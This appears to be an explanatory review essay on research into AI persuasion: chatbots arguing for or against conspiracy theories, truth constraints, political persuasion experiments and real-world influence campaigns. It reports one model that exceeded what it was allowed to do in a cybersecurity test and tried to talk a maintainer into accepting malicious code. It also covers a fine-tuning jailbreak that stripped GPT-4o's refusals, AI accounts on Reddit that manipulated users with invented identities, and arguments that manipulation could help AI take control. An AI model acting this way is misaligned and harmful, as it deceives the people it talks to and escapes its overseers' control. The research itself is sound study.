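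FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026), from Queensland University of Technology in Australia, tested this in late 2024 in *Just Asking Questions*. They asked seven chatbots between 5 and 15 questions about each of nine conspiracy theories, writing as someone "casually curious". Some questions were neutral, such as "What are chemtrails?", and others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

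The chatbots mostly answered with facts that contradicted the theories, slightly more often for the leading questions (78%) than for the neutral ones (73%). But they differed greatly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock reply instead of answering 36 of the questions, mostly political ones. Grok-2 Mini in its "Fun Mode" often treated a theory and the evidence against it as equally credible, joked about serious subjects, and directed people who asked about 9/11 to websites that promote the conspiracy theory.

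The chatbots were firmest about theories that were racist or concerned 9/11, and weakest on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, where they often left several possibilities open and encouraged people to look into them. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies add guardrails topic by topic, focusing most on topics that could embarrass them. However, they could not see the guardrails, and they acknowledge that real open questions about the assassination may explain the Kennedy answers. They argue that developers should train models to recognise conspiratorial styles of questioning on any topic, because a list of forbidden theories will always lag behind new ones. A truth constraint has the same advantage, because it doesn't require anyone to list theories in advance.

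The audit is two years old, and the chatbots in it are long out of date. More recent tests have had mixed results. The chatbots that Huo described in August 2026 mostly debunked foreign propaganda. In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some of these errors occurred even after Full Fact had published articles correcting the claims.

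### Who decides whether the model is truthful

In July 2026, Costello and colleagues added Study 4 to their paper and changed its title from January's *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* to *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Study 3 was in both versions, so the new title mostly reflects a shift in emphasis from the models' abilities to what developers can do about them. The word "unless" is a little too strong, because bunking still raised belief under the truth constraint.

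They conclude that the truth has no automatic advantage when an AI argues for it, but that developers can design one. In January they wrote that this would take "sustained, deliberate design choices". The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 support this conclusion, since a prompt gave the truth an advantage with one model and default guardrails did so with the other.

This solution doesn't stop a developer or user who wants to mislead people, because they can leave the truth constraint out. Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, told The Wall Street Journal that people should keep in mind that a chatbot may have instructions not to be entirely accurate or neutral. Someone talking to a chatbot usually can't see its system prompt, so they can't check.

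Even companies that try to prevent misuse rely partly on the prompt to do so. In its system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Other developers use the API to build their own products on the model, and they write their own prompts.

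Guardrails built in through training are harder to leave out, but people can still remove them. Kowal and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4o using OpenAI's own service for customising models. The model had refused between 9% and 39% of requests to persuade people of clearly harmful things, depending on the topic, but afterwards it refused no more than 2%. People can do the same to an open model, like the small one in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, without going through the developer.

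## AI safety writers and the question of manipulation at scale

People who want a model that argues for falsehoods can therefore get one. The harm they could do with it depends partly on whether the public would listen, which is uncertain because everyone in the bunking experiments had signed up to take part in a study.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this definition, the bunking experiments already involved manipulation, because the models invented evidence. Paltering probably counts too, even though people could in principle check each statement. So the dispute is mostly about whether anyone could manipulate large numbers of people who hadn't volunteered.

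### Who uses Costello's work, and for what

Four of the nine authors on Costello and colleagues' bunking paper are at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and FAR.AI made the jailbroken version of GPT-4o for Study 1. In its web profile *Thomas Costello*, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences lists Costello and FAR.AI in its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. The project aims to assess the risks of deception and disinformation by AI and find ways to reduce them.

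Begmuratov, a newcomer to the field, partly reproduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation in early 2026 during a five-week project course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Four models that anyone can download tried to promote conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time. In small models, safety training was also less effective in languages with little training data, such as Uzbek.

Kowal and colleagues defend measuring only attempts by pointing out that an attempt that seems to fail can still create doubt or influence someone more vulnerable than the test participants. That is a good reason to want models to refuse, but it doesn't show how much damage the attempts would do.

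Writers cite the 2024 debunking study for different purposes. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, cites it as evidence of how persuasive AI has become. Linch notes that the study didn't compare the chatbot with human persuaders, but considers the result far better than earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. Simon links to the same study as an example of how AI persuasion could benefit the public, alongside helping people quit smoking. Both readings are fair, since whether this ability is good depends on who writes the AI's instructions.

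### Voters and expert persuaders

Costello also worked on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of the main studies that people cite as a warning about elections. It appeared in *Nature* in December 2025, and Rand (2025), in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, lists Costello among its eight authors. Participants talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, according to Scientific American, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100.

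The conversations changed people's preferences several times as much as typical political ads do. About a third of the change lasted for weeks, PsyPost reports, and the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Costello found the same pattern with conspiracy theories, and here it appeared in politics, where people usually have firm loyalties.

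The study also gives a reason to doubt that telling models to be truthful is enough. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that the models could spread inaccuracies unevenly "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". This could happen because a model has better information about one side. However, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether a real campaign could get the same results (Nature Asia, 2025).

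Ads are a fairly weak comparison, and a campaign can also hire people to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with some of the best human persuaders they could find. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

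The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they became only slightly more persuasive, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

The AI lost its advantage over these coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took around 95 seconds to write 54. These limits also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. So the AI seems to have won mostly by saying more than a person can type in the same time.

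Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. These findings are good support for Costello's argument that people cannot check claims during a conversation, and they come from ordinary political topics rather than conspiracy theories.

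In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional from a fundraising firm. Compared with a control conversation, the professionals raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. Linch objects that the researchers overstate this result, because people may decide differently when more than a pound is at stake.

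The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. A single chatbot conversation is therefore unlikely to settle someone's opinion permanently, but a campaign only needs the effect to last until election day.

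Import AI (2026), a newsletter widely read in the field, covered an early version of the study and quoted its conclusion that what matters now is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people use this ability. The revised paper says that even if every campaign has access to the same models, the companies that make them could still tilt the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Relying on guardrails carries this risk because a company that can stop its model from promoting conspiracy theories can also stop it from promoting a policy the company dislikes.

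### Getting people to listen

Simon thinks it is much harder to get someone's attention than to be persuasive. He cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025), which estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce. A saving of a quarter to a half would interest campaigns, but it is much smaller than one might expect from a technology that writes arguments almost for free.

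Attention limits Costello's hopes as much as his fears, since a debunking chatbot also has to find people who will talk to it.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay also posted on the forum LessWrong, looks for signs of AI persuasion outside experiments and finds almost none. It cites the voter study that Costello co-wrote as part of the evidence that AI can persuade in principle. But campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans did worse in key races than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them.

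The election result is weak evidence about chatbots, because the money went to ads, which can't respond to a voter's doubts, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The text messages are better evidence. Of the people who replied, 10% to 20% kept talking for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters the campaign targeted. That is a tiny share, but an hour is far longer than a typical conversation in Costello's experiments. At this rate, a campaign that texted a million people would have 1,700 to 3,400 conversations of that length, which might matter in a close local race but almost nowhere else.

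Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's reports on covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran. None of the five operations in the first report gained any real audience, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. That report dates from 2024, when models were weaker, and a successful operation might have gone undetected. Still, the report suggests that difficulty producing convincing text was not what had been holding propagandists back.

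He adds that people who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This applies to the bunking experiments but not to the 2024 debunking study, which selected believers.

An unauthorised experiment on Reddit is harder to reconcile with the doubts. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post in a forum where people invite others to change their views, without disclosing that the accounts were AI. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users give to comments that changed or seriously challenged their view. Linch reports that this put them in the 98th percentile of the forum's users, well above what OpenAI's tests of a similar skill had suggested. The accounts also invented identities, such as a rape victim and a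 trauma counsellor.

The experiment manipulated people who had not agreed to take part, using the kind of lies an ethics board would normally forbid. Researchers who follow the rules may therefore underestimate what a dishonest operator could achieve. But these people had asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI didn't have to get their attention first.

Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader at persuasion, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. In December, Linch (2026) argued in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could soon become better at manipulation than any human, and that this ability would be central to many of the ways AI might take control from people.

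Models have shown early signs of trying to influence people without being asked. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI adds that cases like this don't show how effective such influence would be.

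### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Most people already give chatbots some attention, so a developer could have its chatbot argue for something during ordinary use instead of sending people text messages. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, from the time of GPT-3, considered this a more plausible route to persuasion than a single brilliant argument. Friends and partners have influence because people spend so much time with them, and an assistant or AI companion might gain similar influence over months.

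Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

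Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to talk about politics.

This is the best evidence so far that results like Costello's don't carry over directly to everyday use. It is weaker evidence that people resist hidden persuasion when they encounter it. The chatbot could argue its position only when the subject came up, and people may not often discuss economic policy with an assistant, so the small effect could mean that they heard few of its arguments. Conspiracy theories are different because curious people raise them on purpose. Someone who asks a biased chatbot whether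 the government sprays chemtrails gives it an immediate chance to persuade them.

Eight weeks may also be too short to build the trust that *Risks from AI persuasion* describes, where people rely on an assistant for advice and let it choose their news. Even a 1-point effect could matter if a large company produced it in all its users at once. The company, or someone able to change its model, would have to decide to do this, and the company would have to keep it secret.

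### What people say they would post

Most people hear about a conspiracy theory from other people, so the effect of bunking also depends on whether the people it persuades pass the theory on. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues asked participants, both before and after they talked to one of the four newer models, to imagine making a public post about their theory. Participants wrote each post and rated how likely they were to share it, from 0 to 100. Five AI models then judged whether the post argued for or against the theory.

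After debunking, the share of people who were more likely than not to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. Bunking had much less effect, even with the models that raised belief the most:

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Change in share willing to post in support (percentage points) |
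|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in willingness to post was statistically significant, although those for Claude and Grok came close. Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking changed willingness to post about three times as much as bunking did.

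The researchers think people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Debunking gives them a reason to keep quiet about a theory even if they still half believe it. The difference between debunking and bunking was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI wanted. Political experiments have shown a similar gap between opinions and actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that what changes people's attitudes does not reliably change what they do.

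If people behave this way online, debunking bots might beat bunking bots even when the two are equally persuasive. Many of the people a bunking bot convinced would keep the theory to themselves, while a debunking bot would leave fewer people spreading it and more arguing against it.

Nobody published anything in Study 4, because the researchers did not want to cause people to spread conspiracy theories. Participants wrote for an imaginary audience a few minutes after the conversation, and they risked nothing by saying they would post a correction. Costello and colleagues reply that earlier research found such intentions to be a useful guide to real sharing. They also argue that participants who wanted to please the researchers would have changed their posts after bunking, when only their beliefs changed. That answers the worry about pleasing the researchers, but a real audience could still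 change the result. In a group where everyone believes the theory, posting a correction may harm someone's reputation more than posting the theory would.

A propagandist also doesn't need to persuade people to post. Bots can publish the claims themselves, and they have no reputation to protect.
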